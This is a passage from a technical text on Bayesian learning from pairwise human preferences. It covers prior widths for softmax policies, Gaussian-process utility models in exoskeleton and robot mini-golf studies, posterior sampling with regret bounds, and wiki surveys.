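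The prior variance was 2 in every experiment, so the results don't show how much the learner's performance depended on it, or whether 25 answers would still have been enough in Acrobot with a much narrower or wider prior.

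## How the strength of the prior changes the learned policy

Wilson and colleagues used a prior variance of 2 for the weights of a softmax policy. People have better intuitions about behaviour than about weights, so it helps to judge this value by working out how policies drawn from the prior would act.

### From weights to behaviour

Take a softmax policy with two actions and one feature, and let h be the feature's value in the current state. The actions' scores are θ₁h and θ₂h. Write g for the gap between them, (θ₁ − θ₂)h. Then

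P(first action) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)).

If both weights are zero, g is zero and the policy chooses each of the two actions with probability 1/2. With more actions, θ = 0 likewise makes all of them equally likely. A zero-mean prior is therefore centred on random behaviour, and its variance determines how far from random the target policy is likely to be.

The variances of the two weights add, so under the prior g is normal with mean zero and variance 2τ²h². For h = 1 this gives:

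| Prior variance τ² | Standard deviation of g | Chance of the first action, middle 95% of policies | Policies outside 0.01 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.40 to 0.60 | practically none |
| 2 | 2 | 0.02 to 0.98 | 2% |
| 200 | 20 | almost 0 to almost 1 | 82% |

Choosing the strong prior means assuming that the expert wants nearly random behaviour. Under the weak prior, near-certain actions are the norm, just as a wide prior pushed most of a viewer's choice probabilities towards 0 or 1. *Statistical Reasoning* (2018) warns of the same effect in regression for yes-or-no data.

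*Logistic regression models* (Newman, Villa and King, 2025) shows that a normal prior with variance π²/3 ≈ 3.29 on the log-odds makes all probabilities about equally likely. The 2012 variance looks sensible by this measure, because a prior variance of 2 gives g, the log-odds of the first action, a variance of 4, which is close to 3.29.

That holds only when h is 1, however. Multiplying a feature by 10 has the same effect on g as multiplying the prior variance by 100, so the three rows of the table also describe a single prior, with variance 2, for features of size 0.1, 1 and 10. Extra features widen the spread, as they do for a linear utility, and the variance of g becomes

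2τ²(h₁² + h₂² + … + hₘ²).

With twenty features of size 1 and a prior variance of 2, about 61 per cent of policies drawn from the prior choose the first of two actions with a probability below 0.01 or above 0.99.

The eight features in Mountain Car are powers and products of the car's position and speed, so their sizes change as the car moves. In the usual version of the task, the position runs from −1.2 to 0.6 and the speed never exceeds 0.07. When the car is at rest near the bottom of the valley, at −0.5, the middle 95 per cent of prior policies accelerate forwards with probability 0.10 to 0.90. At position 0 and full speed, the range is only 0.43 to 0.57. At rest at the far left, 37 per cent of policies accelerate forwards with probability below 0.01 or above 0.99. The same prior makes the choice of action nearly random in one state and often nearly certain in another, and the engineer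 may not have intended either.

In regression, Newman and colleagues' remedy is to rescale every feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and divide the variance of 3.29 by the number of coefficients. For a two-action softmax policy with m rescaled features, the same reasoning gives τ² = 1.64/m, or about 0.2 for eight features.

### The same answers under three priors

The effect on the learned policy is easiest to see with a robot that takes a single step. A step to the right is +1 and a step to the left is −1, and the distance counts only the action, so the two possible clips are 2 apart. Let p be the probability that the policy steps right, and let h = σ = 1. The policy's expected distance is 2(1 − p) from the rightward clip and 2p from the leftward one, so the expert prefers the rightward clip with probability Φ(4p − 2).

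She compares the two clips ten times. The table gives the learned probability of stepping right, first for the MAP policy and then averaged over the posterior.

| Prior variance | 8 of 10 for right: MAP | 8 of 10: average | 10 of 10 for right: MAP | 10 of 10: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

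Under the strong prior, ten unanimous answers barely move the robot from a coin toss. The middle prior gives sensible results in both cases.

The posterior average of 0.87 is surprisingly high. Eight answers out of ten fit best with a target that steps right 71 per cent of the time, and the MAP policy does the same. But a policy that always steps right still gives each contrary answer a probability of Φ(−2) = 0.023, so its likelihood stays at about 6 per cent of the maximum, however large its weights are. A prior variance of 200 puts most of the prior probability on such large weights, so policies that step right more than 99 per cent of the time hold 43 per cent of the posterior. Raising the prior variance to 20,000 increases the average to 0.98 with no change in the answers.

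### Why a flat prior fails

A flat prior, which has the same density k at every θ, is the extreme case of this widening, and it gives no posterior at all. The proof starts from the bound on one answer's influence: if the clips in comparison i are Dᵢ apart, every policy gives either answer a probability of at least Φ(−Dᵢ/σ). Multiplying over the n answers shows that, for every θ,

likelihood ≥ c, where c = Φ(−D₁/σ) × … × Φ(−Dₙ/σ) > 0.

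Bayes' rule divides by p(D), the total of prior times likelihood over all parameter values. That total is at least k × c × (volume of the parameter space). Because the volume is infinite, this bound is infinite for any positive c, even the value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ for ten comparisons of clips 2σ apart.

With a linear utility, a flat prior can work. If the utility difference is θ in units of σ, a contrary answer has probability Φ(−θ), which falls towards zero faster than e^(−θ²/2) as θ grows. The total under the curve is then finite. Ming-Hui Chen and Qi-Man Shao found the exact conditions in 2000, and Qin and Hobert (2017), in *Convergence complexity analysis of Albert and Chib's algorithm for Bayesian probit regression*, restate them. For each answer, take the winner's features minus the loser's. The flat prior gives a proper posterior exactly when

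1. these differences cover every direction in feature space, so that each combination of features differs in at least one comparison, and
2. some set of strictly positive weights, one per answer, makes the weighted differences add up to zero.

The second condition rules out complete separation. If some θ predicted every answer correctly, each winner would have a higher utility than its loser, and no positive weights could make the differences sum to zero. In the eight-of-ten example with one feature, a weight of 1 on each of the eight answers and 4 on each of the other two gives 8 − 8 = 0, so the posterior is proper. With ten of ten, all the differences have the same sign, so the posterior is improper. A proper Gaussian prior always gives a proper posterior, for either kind of model.

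A proper prior can still leave the posterior without a mean. Some statisticians prefer the Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails than the Gaussian, because it shrinks large coefficients less. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (2015) proves that, under independent Cauchy priors, a coefficient has no posterior mean if its predictor separates the data by itself. In the policy model, a Cauchy prior gives a posterior with no mean whatever the data, because the prior has no mean and the likelihood never falls below the positive floor c.

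### What the answers never settle

Some features of the prior remain in the posterior however many answers the expert gives. A softmax policy's behaviour depends only on the differences between the actions' weights, so 8 of the 16 directions in Mountain Car's parameter space and 20 of the 100 in the bicycle's have no effect on anything the expert could see.

In those directions the posterior equals the prior, however many answers the expert gives. With two actions and a prior variance of 2, the average of a feature's two weights always has a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of each weight can therefore fall only from 1.41 to 1, even if the expert's answers completely determine the policy's behaviour. The gaps between the weights are a better measure of how much the robot has learned than the individual weights, and the policy's behaviour is better still.

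Fixing the last action's weights at zero removes the redundancy but changes the prior on behaviour. With three or more actions and a variance of 2 on the remaining weights, the gap between the last action and any other has a variance of 2h², while the gap between two others has a variance of 4h², so the prior treats the last action differently for no reason. Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, required that swapping two teams or dropping one make no difference to a prior on sports teams' strengths. Independent Gaussians on the logarithms of the strengths satisfied his criteria, and a softmax policy compares its actions' scores in the same way that the Bradley-Terry model compares log-strengths. It is simpler to keep the redundant direction and sample it from its prior, as *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Bradley–Terry Models with Ties*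 (2024) does for the average strength in each round of its sampler.

In the other directions, the prior's penalty stays fixed as evidence accumulates, so informative answers eventually outweigh it. *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) proves for the Thurstone-Mosteller model that, under suitable conditions, the distribution of estimates approaches a normal distribution around the true utilities even without a prior.

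How soon this happens for a policy depends on how close the target is to deterministic. As with a linear utility, we can compare the prior's precision with the information in one answer, but now g affects the answer only through p. In the one-step example with a prior variance of 2, the prior carries less information than one answer if the target steps right 71 per cent of the time, but about as much as 340 answers if the target steps right 98 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent, the policy is on a plateau, so the answers reveal little about the size of its weights.

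### One policy from a whole posterior

Wilson and colleagues mention averaging over the posterior as one way to choose which policy to run, but they used the MAP policy in their experiments.

The MAP estimate depends on how the policy is parameterised. Before any answers, the prior density over the weights peaks at θ = 0, which means a coin toss in every state. If the one-step policy is described by the probability p instead, a prior variance of 2 on the weights gives a density with two peaks, at p = 0.02 and p = 0.98. The beliefs are identical, but the "most probable" policy has changed from random to almost deterministic. Averages of p don't depend on the parameterisation.

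With many parameters, the point of highest prior density can also be unlike nearly every draw from the prior. For the bicycle's 100 weights with variance 2, the length of θ is about 14, give or take 1. Draws near zero almost never occur, even though the density peaks there. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt use a similar calculation in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (2017) to warn that independent priors that look harmless individually can be very informative together.

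Averaging can be much more sensitive to an overly wide prior than the MAP estimate is, as the 0.87 showed. It can also mix incompatible plans. If half the posterior policies steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, averaging their action probabilities at each step makes the robot waver in front of it. Drawing one policy from the posterior and following it for a whole run avoids this, but the policy drawn will sometimes be a bad one.

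### What published tests found

Published sensitivity studies vary priors on utilities or regression coefficients. None seems to have varied the prior on policy parameters.

*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to testing how the prior's strength changes the learned policy. Its agent uses comparisons between whole trajectories to learn a reward for each state and action, then plans the best policy for those rewards. One version uses a zero-mean Gaussian prior on the rewards with a logistic likelihood. Novoseller and colleagues raised the prior variance from 1 to 30 in RiverSwim, a small test problem, and from 0.0001 to 0.1 in a simplified Mountain Car, with 30 runs per setting. They report that performance was largely robust to these and other settings.

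This result probably doesn't carry over to policy parameters. Doubling every reward leaves the best plan unchanged, so a prior that only scales all the rewards equally does little harm, whereas doubling every weight of a softmax policy makes its behaviour more deterministic. The simulated users in these tests also made almost no errors, so the tests provide little evidence about noisy answers.

*Scalable Bayesian Inference for Bradley–Terry Models with Ties* used 877 comparisons by 18 people to estimate the risk of female genital mutilation in the wards of South Yorkshire. Its Gaussian prior gave neighbouring wards similar risks. The estimates hardly changed between the lowest and highest prior variances that the data supported. Only a variance below that range visibly changed them, shrinking them and smoothing them across the map.

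Newman and colleagues measured the effect of sample size in simulated logistic regressions. They compared a vague prior, with standard deviation 1,000, with one of standard deviation 1.28. These are the results for a slope whose true value was 0.3, over 100 simulated data sets:

| Observations | Mean squared error, vague prior | Mean squared error, tighter prior | 95% intervals containing the truth, vague | The same, tighter |
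|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.09 | 0.20 | 78% | 93% |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 94% | 96% |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 97% | 96% |

The choice of prior mattered a great deal with 15 observations and hardly at all with 100. However, the comparison favoured the tighter prior, because the true slope was close to zero, where that prior is centred. When the true slope is further from zero, a tight prior can pull the estimate too close to zero. In another of their simulations, with three predictors, 50 observations and a prior standard deviation of about 0.6, the average estimate of a slope of −0.6 was −0.30.

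### Arguments for a strong prior and for a weak one

The main argument for a strong prior is that it prevents a handful of noisy answers from producing extreme estimates when the expert answers only a few dozen questions. Gelman and colleagues give an example from a survey of about 3,000 people, in which the most attractive parents had 8 percentage points more daughters than the others, with a standard error of 3.3. A flat prior gives a 99.2 per cent chance that such parents really have more daughters. But human sex ratios vary very little between groups, and a prior that reflects this, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, reduces the estimated difference from 8 points to 0.2.

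But in that example they knew what zero meant and had good reason to expect a value near it. For a softmax policy, zero means acting at random, which is seldom what an expert wants. It isn't a cautious default either, since a rider who chooses actions at random will soon fall off the bicycle. Suppose the target's score gap is 4 throughout a ten-step clip. It then takes its highest-scoring action at all ten steps with probability 0.83. If a strong prior shrinks the gap to 1, that probability drops to 0.04.

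The engineer can undo some of this damage by always running the action with the highest score, since shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't change which action that is. But a strong prior shrinks the poorly tested weights most, so the ranking of the actions can still change. A better solution is to move the centre of the prior. Wilson and colleagues derive their gradient for a prior with any mean μ and then set μ to zero. If the engineer has a mediocre controller that keeps the bicycle upright, she could use its weights as μ and keep the variance small.

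A weak prior makes sense when there are plenty of informative answers, because it biases the estimates less and good controllers are often close to deterministic. With few answers in the one-step robot example, a prior variance of 200 replaced a bias towards random behaviour with a bias towards certainty. For most tasks with a few dozen answers, a moderate variance on rescaled features seems better, though nobody has tested this on the 2012 tasks.

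### Ways of setting the width

The engineer can start by drawing a hundred policies from the prior and simulating each one. If nearly all the simulated bicycles twitch at random, or nearly all lock the handlebars to one side, the variance is wrong for her features. Gelman and colleagues recommend judging priors by the data they would generate, which takes little extra work here because the method already needs a simulator.

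She can also choose τ² from a belief about the target's behaviour. *Statistical Reasoning* proposes asking for bounds that almost certainly contain the probabilities. If she is 99 per cent sure that the target's chance of taking the first action is between 0.01 and 0.99, g must have a standard deviation of 1.78, which means τ² = 1.6 for a single feature of size 1.

The engineer can test the prior's width against the expert's own answers by fitting the model under several variances and checking which best predicts answers held out of the fit. This is straightforward but needs a lot of data. After eight of ten answers favour the right, the one-step model predicts that the next answer will too with probability 0.80 under a variance of 2 and 0.89 under a variance of 200. If the true rate is 0.80, the engineer would need about 240 held-out answers for the gap between the two variances' average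 log scores to reach two standard errors, far more than the 50 questions that sufficed in Mountain Car.

Another option is to choose the variance that maximises the evidence, p(D), which is the probability of the answers averaged over the prior. Anceschi and colleagues give the evidence in closed form for a linear utility with the probit likelihood. This method uses all the answers and penalises priors that spread their probability over poor explanations. With eight of ten in the one-step example, the evidence for a variance of 2 is 1.4 times that for 0.02 and 4.3 times that for 200. This ranking is right, but these ratios support it only weakly.

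When all ten judgements agree, maximising the evidence fails to select a finite prior variance. The evidence is 0.002 at a variance of 0.02, 0.16 at 2 and 0.37 at 200, and it keeps rising towards 0.40 as the prior widens. The method therefore gives no answer in the case where the estimate depends most on the prior.

A hierarchical prior gives the width τ its own prior, so the posterior averages over widths instead of using a single value. Gelman and colleagues suggest a half-normal distribution (the positive half of a bell curve) for a standard deviation whose scale the analyst knows well, and a heavier-tailed one if the analyst is less sure. They warn that a half-Cauchy prior with unit scale puts more than 1 per cent of its probability on standard deviations above 50. For a softmax policy with features of size 1, a standard deviation that large means almost completely deterministic behaviour.

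The prior on τ must also be proper. In the policy model, the evidence does not fall to zero as τ grows, because the likelihood has a positive lower bound, so a flat prior on τ gives a posterior with an infinite integral, just as a flat prior on θ does. The engineer still has to specify how deterministic she expects the target to be, but she can now do so with a prior on one number instead of a hundred.

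## Robots and exoskeletons judged by people: a posterior over utility

A prior on policy weights is hard to set because its effect on behaviour changes with the features, the state and the number of actions. An engineer can avoid this by keeping the probit likelihood and putting the Gaussian prior on utility instead. The engineer then infers how much a person likes each behaviour and looks for a policy with high utility. Chu and Ghahramani worked out the mathematics for preferences in general, and roboticists later applied it to the judgements of people who watched robots or wore exoskeletons.

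### A prior on whole functions

Suppose a walker is trying an exoskeleton, a powered frame that moves her legs, and the engineer wants to find the step length she likes best. If each step length has its own utility with an independent prior, the engineer learns nothing about 13 cm when she compares 12 cm with 14 cm. If utility is step length times a weight, the best step is always the longest or the shortest.

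A Gaussian process is a prior that avoids both problems. It is a distribution over whole utility functions, under which the utilities of any list of options are jointly Gaussian. "Zero-mean" means that every utility is centred on zero before any answers. A formula called the kernel gives the covariance between the utilities of two options from their features. Chu and Ghahramani's main example is

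K(x, x′) = exp(−(κ/2) × (x − x′)²),

with the squared differences summed if there are several features. The covariance is 1 for identical options and close to zero for very different ones, and κ sets how quickly it falls. A function drawn from this prior is a smooth curve that wanders above and below zero. With the kernel τ²xx′ instead, the Gaussian process is just a feature multiplied by a weight with a Gaussian prior, so the linear utility is a special case.

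### Three step lengths and two answers

This example uses three equally spaced step lengths, short, medium and long, with σ = 1 and κ chosen so that neighbours have a covariance of 0.5. Doubling the distance raises the covariance to the fourth power, so short and long have a covariance of about 0.06. The walker prefers medium to short, and then long to medium.

The MAP utilities maximise

ln Φ(u(medium) − u(short)) + ln Φ(u(long) − u(medium)) − ½uᵀC⁻¹u,

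where u is the list of the three utilities and C is the table of their covariances. The last term is the ridge penalty again, adjusted for the fact that similar options should have similar utilities. The solution is −0.48 for short, 0 for medium and 0.48 for long.

To prove that the negative log posterior is convex, Chu and Ghahramani take its second derivative along an arbitrary direction in which option i's utility changes at rate yᵢ. It equals

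yᵀC⁻¹y + Σₖ h(zₖ)(h(zₖ) + zₖ) × (y_winner − y_loser)² / σ²,

where h(z) = φ(z)/Φ(z) and the sum runs over the answers. The prior's term cannot be negative because C is a covariance matrix. The squares cannot be negative either, so the proof only needs h(z) + z to be positive. It is, because h(z) is the mean of a standard normal variable restricted to values above −z, and such a mean must itself be above −z.

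The same second derivative gives the width of the Laplace approximation, under which the probability that the walker will prefer option r to option s is

Φ((m_r − m_s) / √(σ² + v)),

where m_r and m_s are the estimated utilities and v is the posterior variance of their difference. The walker has not compared long with short. Their estimated difference is 0.97 with a variance of 1.26, so the formula gives long a 0.74 chance of winning. The exact posterior gives 0.76.

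The kernel also supplies estimates for step lengths she has never tried:

| Step length | Estimated utility |
|---|---|
| Short | −0.48 |
| Medium | 0.00 |
| Long | 0.48 |
| One spacing beyond long | 0.26 |
| Two spacings beyond long | 0.03 |

The person preferred the longer step in both answers, yet the estimated utility falls beyond the longest step tested. This happens because the prior mean is zero, so the estimate returns to zero far from any tested option. A linear utility would have kept rising. The engineer cannot tell from the two answers which extrapolation is right, and has to choose one through the kernel.

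### Letting the answers set the kernel

Chu and Ghahramani choose κ and the noise by maximising the evidence. Under the Laplace approximation it has an explicit formula,

evidence ≈ exp(−S) × |I + CΛ|^(−1/2),

where S is the negative log posterior at its minimum (leaving out constants) and Λ holds the second derivatives of the negative log likelihood. The exponential rewards a good fit with modest utilities. The determinant penalises settings under which the answers had to narrow the prior a lot. In the example the formula gives 0.241, close to the exact 0.245.

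With only two answers, however, maximising the evidence would go badly wrong, because it would lead us to infer that the walker's utility is linear and her judgement perfect. The evidence rises towards 0.5 as κ shrinks towards zero and σ shrinks even faster. The utility function is then almost a straight line and the walker almost never errs, so if one answer favours the longer step, the other is bound to as well.

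Chu and Ghahramani's own tests used more data, with five sets of numerical measurements turned into pairwise preferences and 100 to 1,000 pairs for training. On three of the five, the Gaussian process made significantly fewer errors on new pairs than a support vector machine, a standard classifier. On data about computer processors, for example, its error rate was 12.1 per cent, compared with 15.3 per cent for the support vector machine. Giving each feature its own κ reduced the error on Boston house prices from 12.9 to 10.4 per cent. On a chemical data set with 27 features, the same change raised the error from 14.4 to 16.6 per cent, probably because the 100 training pairs were too few to estimate 28 quantities.

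Computing time grows with the cube of the number of distinct options but barely increases with the number of comparisons, which suits experiments where a person compares a short list of gaits many times.

### A robot that plays mini-golf

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, used this model to teach a robot arm a version of mini-golf. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, and the utility depended on these two features. Ten people each gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9, then answered 50 questions about which of two shots they preferred. The robot never saw the scores.

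Bıyık and colleagues used a probit likelihood and a zero-mean Gaussian process prior. They removed the arbitrary origin of utility by fixing the utility of one reference shot at zero. This adds an assumption to the prior, although they say it adds none because one can subtract a constant from any utility function without changing the preferences. Under their kernel, the utility of a shot very different from the reference has standard deviation 1, so the difference between its utility and the reference's also has standard deviation 1. For two other shots that differ as much, the difference in utility has standard deviation 1.41. Under the prior, preferences are therefore milder on average in comparisons that involve the reference shot.

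To choose a question, the program computes how uncertain the answer is and subtracts how uncertain it would still be if the utility function were known. This is similar to Wilson and colleagues' Expected Belief Change, but uses entropy instead of absolute differences.

Each person answered 15 questions for each of three methods and 5 random ones for testing. The results, with standard errors, were:

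| Method | Test answers predicted correctly | Rating of the final shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |
| Linear utility, chosen questions | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |

The Gaussian process's advantage in prediction amounts to 37 correct answers out of 50, compared with 31 for the linear model. Both this advantage and the difference in ratings were statistically significant. The task was hard for the linear utility, which always peaks at an extreme of speed and angle and so could never favour a target in the middle. In simulations where the true utility was linear, the linear model learned faster, although the Gaussian process eventually matched it.

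The human participants wrote down their scores before they judged any shots, so the study tests how well the method recovers a known ranking of targets. It provides less evidence about vaguer judgements, such as whether a movement feels comfortable.

### Gaits for an exoskeleton

In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) aimed to make walking in an exoskeleton comfortable. Three able-bodied people walked in Atalante, an exoskeleton with 12 powered joints. The researchers had computed a stable gait in advance for each of 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 cm. Because each step length determines a gait, it serves as the policy parameter, and finding the best policy means finding which of the 15 step lengths has the highest utility.

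Each person completed 20 trials and compared each gait with the one before it. Walkers could decline to choose, in which case the program recorded nothing. They could also ask for a step that was longer or shorter by 10 or 20 per cent of the range. The program recorded this as a preference for the suggested gait over the one just walked, even if the walker had never tried the suggested gait. In simulations on 100 random utility functions, these suggestions always improved the results.

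Tucker and colleagues used the probit likelihood and fixed the prior by hand, with a variance of 0.005 for each utility, a noise standard deviation of 0.02 per gait, and a length scale (the distance over which utilities stay similar) of 0.03 metres. Those numbers mean little until we convert them into prior-to-noise ratios. With the usual squared-exponential kernel, they are:

| Difference in step length | Ratio s | Prior chance that one gait wins over 90% of the time |
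|---|---|---|
| 0.7 cm (neighbouring gaits) | 0.6 | 3% |
| 3 cm | 2.2 | 56% |
| 10 cm (shortest and longest) | 3.5 | 72% |

This seems a reasonable description of someone who can hardly tell neighbouring gaits apart but has firm views about the extremes. In simulations with random utility functions, the researchers used a ratio of only 1 for very different options.

After the 20 trials, each of the three people walked with the gaits that had the highest, average and lowest estimated utility, in random order, and ranked them without knowing which was which. All three people's rankings matched the model's, which would happen by chance with probability 1/216. One person also did two searches over pairs of parameters (step length with step duration, and step length with step width), and those rankings matched the model's too.

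The test shows that the model could separate good gaits from bad ones, but not that it had found the best gait. The human trials had no baseline, so they don't show whether it found good gaits faster than another method would. The likelihood also treats the comparisons as independent, although the walker compares each gait with the ones before and after it, so the same impression enters two comparisons.

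A grid of gaits becomes unmanageable as parameters are added, since six parameters with ten values each give a million combinations. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020), Tucker, Cheng and colleagues from the same group avoided this problem by searching along one line through the parameter space at a time. *POLAR* (2022) describes later uses of preference-based learning on a two-legged robot and a powered prosthesis, where it replaced much of the manual tuning.

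In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned six parameters of the torque that a hip exoskeleton applies during each stride. Five healthy people made 20 comparisons at each of three walking speeds. The model again combined a probit likelihood with a zero-mean Gaussian process prior, and the researchers fixed its settings in advance. For two very different torque curves, the ratio s is 10, so the prior gives a 90 per cent chance that a person would pick the same one more than nine times in ten.

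In validation trials, people preferred their optimised curve to a random one 90.7 per cent of the time. Most people would probably prefer any sensible curve to a random one, so a better test of personalisation would have each walker compare their own curve with one optimised for somebody else. The choices did become less one-sided when the random curve resembled the optimised one.

Liu and colleagues recorded indifference as two opposite answers. This moves the two estimated utilities closer together unless they were already equal, because the pair of answers contributes Φ(z) × Φ(−z) to the likelihood, which is 0.25 at z = 0 and 0.13 at z = 1. Liu and colleagues had reasoned that the estimates would not change. Moving them together seems a sensible use of the walker's answer, and it keeps information that the 2019 program discarded.

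### What replaces the trajectory distance

With a posterior over utility, the engineer no longer has to measure how far each clip is from a candidate policy's behaviour. Updating it takes only matrix arithmetic, whereas Wilson and colleagues have to run new simulations whenever the sampler moves to new parameters. The utilities also have a single MAP estimate, while a posterior over policy parameters can have several peaks.

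Averaging utility functions is also safer than averaging policy parameters. In the earlier example of a robot that should turn round, policies that turned left and right were equally good, but averaging their parameters sent the robot straight ahead. A utility function can be high for both turns and low for going straight, and the average of many such functions will be too.

The drawback is that a utility function does not specify how to act. With 15 gaits or a two-parameter golf shot, the engineer can check the options one by one. For a robot that must choose an action many times a second, the engineer has to solve a planning problem for every utility function of interest, and a planning error can make the robot act badly even when the utility was learned well.

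The kernel still contains a distance. If two options differ by about 1 in each of a hundred features that the person ignores, then with κ = 1 their covariance is about e⁻⁵⁰, and the engineer learns practically nothing about one from an answer about the other. The engineer must therefore pick a few relevant features. Bıyık and colleagues accept this, and say that using the whole trajectory as the features is often unrealistic. Still, features such as shot speed and angle are usually easier to choose than a distance between entire trajectories, and with enough answers the evidence can help to set their scales.

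### Acting on a draw from the posterior

Before each trial, Tucker and colleagues' program drew a utility function from the approximate posterior and chose the gait that maximized it. If it had always chosen the gait with the highest estimated utility, it might have settled too early on a mediocre one. This method, posterior sampling, goes back to William Thompson in 1933. The posterior is wide at first, so the draws differ and the walker tries many gaits. As the posterior narrows, the draws become more alike and she mostly gets gaits she likes.

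Novoseller and colleagues extended this to tasks with many states in Dueling Posterior Sampling. The agent has no simulator, so it must learn how its actions change the state as well as what the person likes. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a set of transition probabilities and a set of rewards from their posteriors, and compute the best policy for them. Do this twice, to get two policies.
2. Run both policies and ask the person which run she prefers.
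3. Update both posteriors.

A run's utility is the sum of the rewards for its state-action pairs. With 10 states and 5 actions there are 50 rewards to learn, and each answer is one bit about two whole runs.

Their theory replaces the probit curve with a straight line, P = 1/2 + utility difference, which gives valid probabilities only for differences between −1/2 and 1/2. The linear form lets the agent treat answers as numerical measurements and use ordinary Bayesian linear regression, which has an exact Gaussian posterior. A line with the same slope as Φ at zero would reach a probability of 1 at a difference of 1.25σ, where Φ is 0.89.

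With this model they proved what they believed to be the first regret guarantee for reinforcement learning from preferences. Regret is the total utility lost by not following the best policy from the start. With high probability, its expected value after T actions grows no faster than

S × √(2AT ln A)

for S states and A actions. Because this grows more slowly than T, the average loss per action goes to zero. The guarantee holds only in the long run, and is loose even then. In RiverSwim, which has six states and two actions, the formula gives about 10√T. If each run lasts 20 steps, this is smaller than the worst possible loss only after about 4,000 comparisons.

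In practice the agent learned much faster than that. Novoseller and colleagues simulated users with logistic or linear noise in RiverSwim, in randomly generated problems and in Mountain Car, with 100 runs of each. Their method clearly beat an earlier preference-based one and came close to an agent that saw the numerical rewards. Gaussian process models often did best, although the proof does not cover them. In RiverSwim, most versions did better with slightly noisy answers than with nearly perfect ones, because noise helped the agent escape an easy but poor policy.

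*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* adapts the idea to cases where an engineer already has old comparisons and cares only about the final policy. Its algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning, uses those comparisons to narrow a Gaussian prior on the rewards, then collects new comparisons between pairs of sampled policies. The likelihood is logistic rather than probit.

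The rater in this model can be wrong in two ways. She may answer carelessly, which adds fresh noise to each comparison. She may also misunderstand the task, so the rewards she has in mind differ from the true ones by a Gaussian error with standard deviation 1/λ. This error is the same in every answer, so repeating the question does not average it out.

The paper proves that the final policy's shortfall is at most of order √(S²AH³/K) after K new comparisons of runs with H steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the comparisons halves the bound, and many old answers from a competent rater lower it much further. But the bound falls to zero as K grows even if λ stays fixed, which is hard to reconcile with the rater model, because even unlimited answers would reveal only what the rater believes the rewards to be. If she wrongly thinks that one route is better than another, more of her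 answers will not correct that.

In RiverSwim and Mountain Car, with simulated raters, the algorithm had lower regret than Dueling Posterior Sampling and a third method. The third method didn't use the old comparisons, so Dueling Posterior Sampling, which did, is the fairer benchmark. The paper also applies both algorithms to Pick-a-Pic, a collection of over 500,000 human choices between generated images. The new algorithm's images scored higher there, but the scores came from an estimated reward rather than new human judges.

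### Preferences that go round in a circle

All these methods give each option a single utility, so they cannot represent a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because that would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). Novoseller and colleagues say an underlying utility is one of the assumptions they would like to relax.

Such preferences can be reasonable. Suppose a walker ranks three gaits, from best to worst, as A, B, C for comfort; B, C, A for speed; and C, A, B for balance. If she always picks the gait that is better on more of these criteria, she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

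Siu Lun Chau, Javier González and Dino Sejdinovic offered a more general model, which puts the Gaussian process on pairs of options. A function g(A, B) gives the strength of the preference for A over B, with the single condition that g(B, A) = −g(A, B). The probability that the person picks A is Φ(g(A, B)/σ) in the terms used here. Under a single utility, g is u(A) − u(B), and the covariance between the preferences in the pairs (A, B) and (C, D) is

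K(A, C) + K(B, D) − K(A, D) − K(B, C).

The general model replaces this with

K(A, C) × K(B, D) − K(A, D) × K(B, C),

which still changes sign when A and B swap places but no longer forces the preferences to add up around a circle.

The general model's extra freedom means that it has to learn every pair separately when the options are unrelated. Suppose there are three such options, each with a prior standard deviation of 1 for its utility, and σ = 1. After a person picks A over B and B over C, the single-utility model gives A a 0.78 chance of being picked over C. The general model gives 0.5, because nothing in it links the third preference to the other two.

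One circle in the answers is also weak evidence against a single utility. In the same example, noise produces a circle in 9 per cent of triples under the single-utility model, and the general model predicts 25 per cent, so observing a circle favours the general model by a factor of less than three. An engineer who suspects real circularity can check by repeating the three comparisons, since noise rarely produces the same circle repeatedly.

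If people's preferences really are circular, no gait is best, and the engineer can no longer choose a policy by maximising utility. The engineer could instead choose the gait with the highest average chance of beating the others, but adding or removing a gait that nobody would choose can then change which gait wins.

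## Opinion surveys: many voters with few answers each

The exoskeleton and mini-golf studies estimated each person's utility separately, using at least 15 answers per person. An opinion survey may have over a thousand voters and hundreds of options, and most voters will never see most of the options. The analyst therefore has to use other voters' answers as well to estimate how much each voter likes each option.

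### The wiki survey

*Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) describes an online survey that asks one question with many possible answers. A visitor sees two ideas at a time and picks one or clicks "I can't decide", for as many pairs as she likes. She can also submit her own idea, and if the organiser approves it, later visitors vote on it.

The New York City Mayor's Office ran an opinion survey for about four months from October 2010, asking how to make the city greener. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, ran a month-long survey on priorities in education that autumn.

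| | New York | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 1,436 | 1,668 |
| Responses, including skips | 31,893 | 28,852 |
| Ideas at the start | 25 | 60 |
| Ideas that visitors submitted | 464 | 534 |
| Ideas in the final pool | 269 | 285 |
| Votes in the statistical model | 26,604 | 23,845 |

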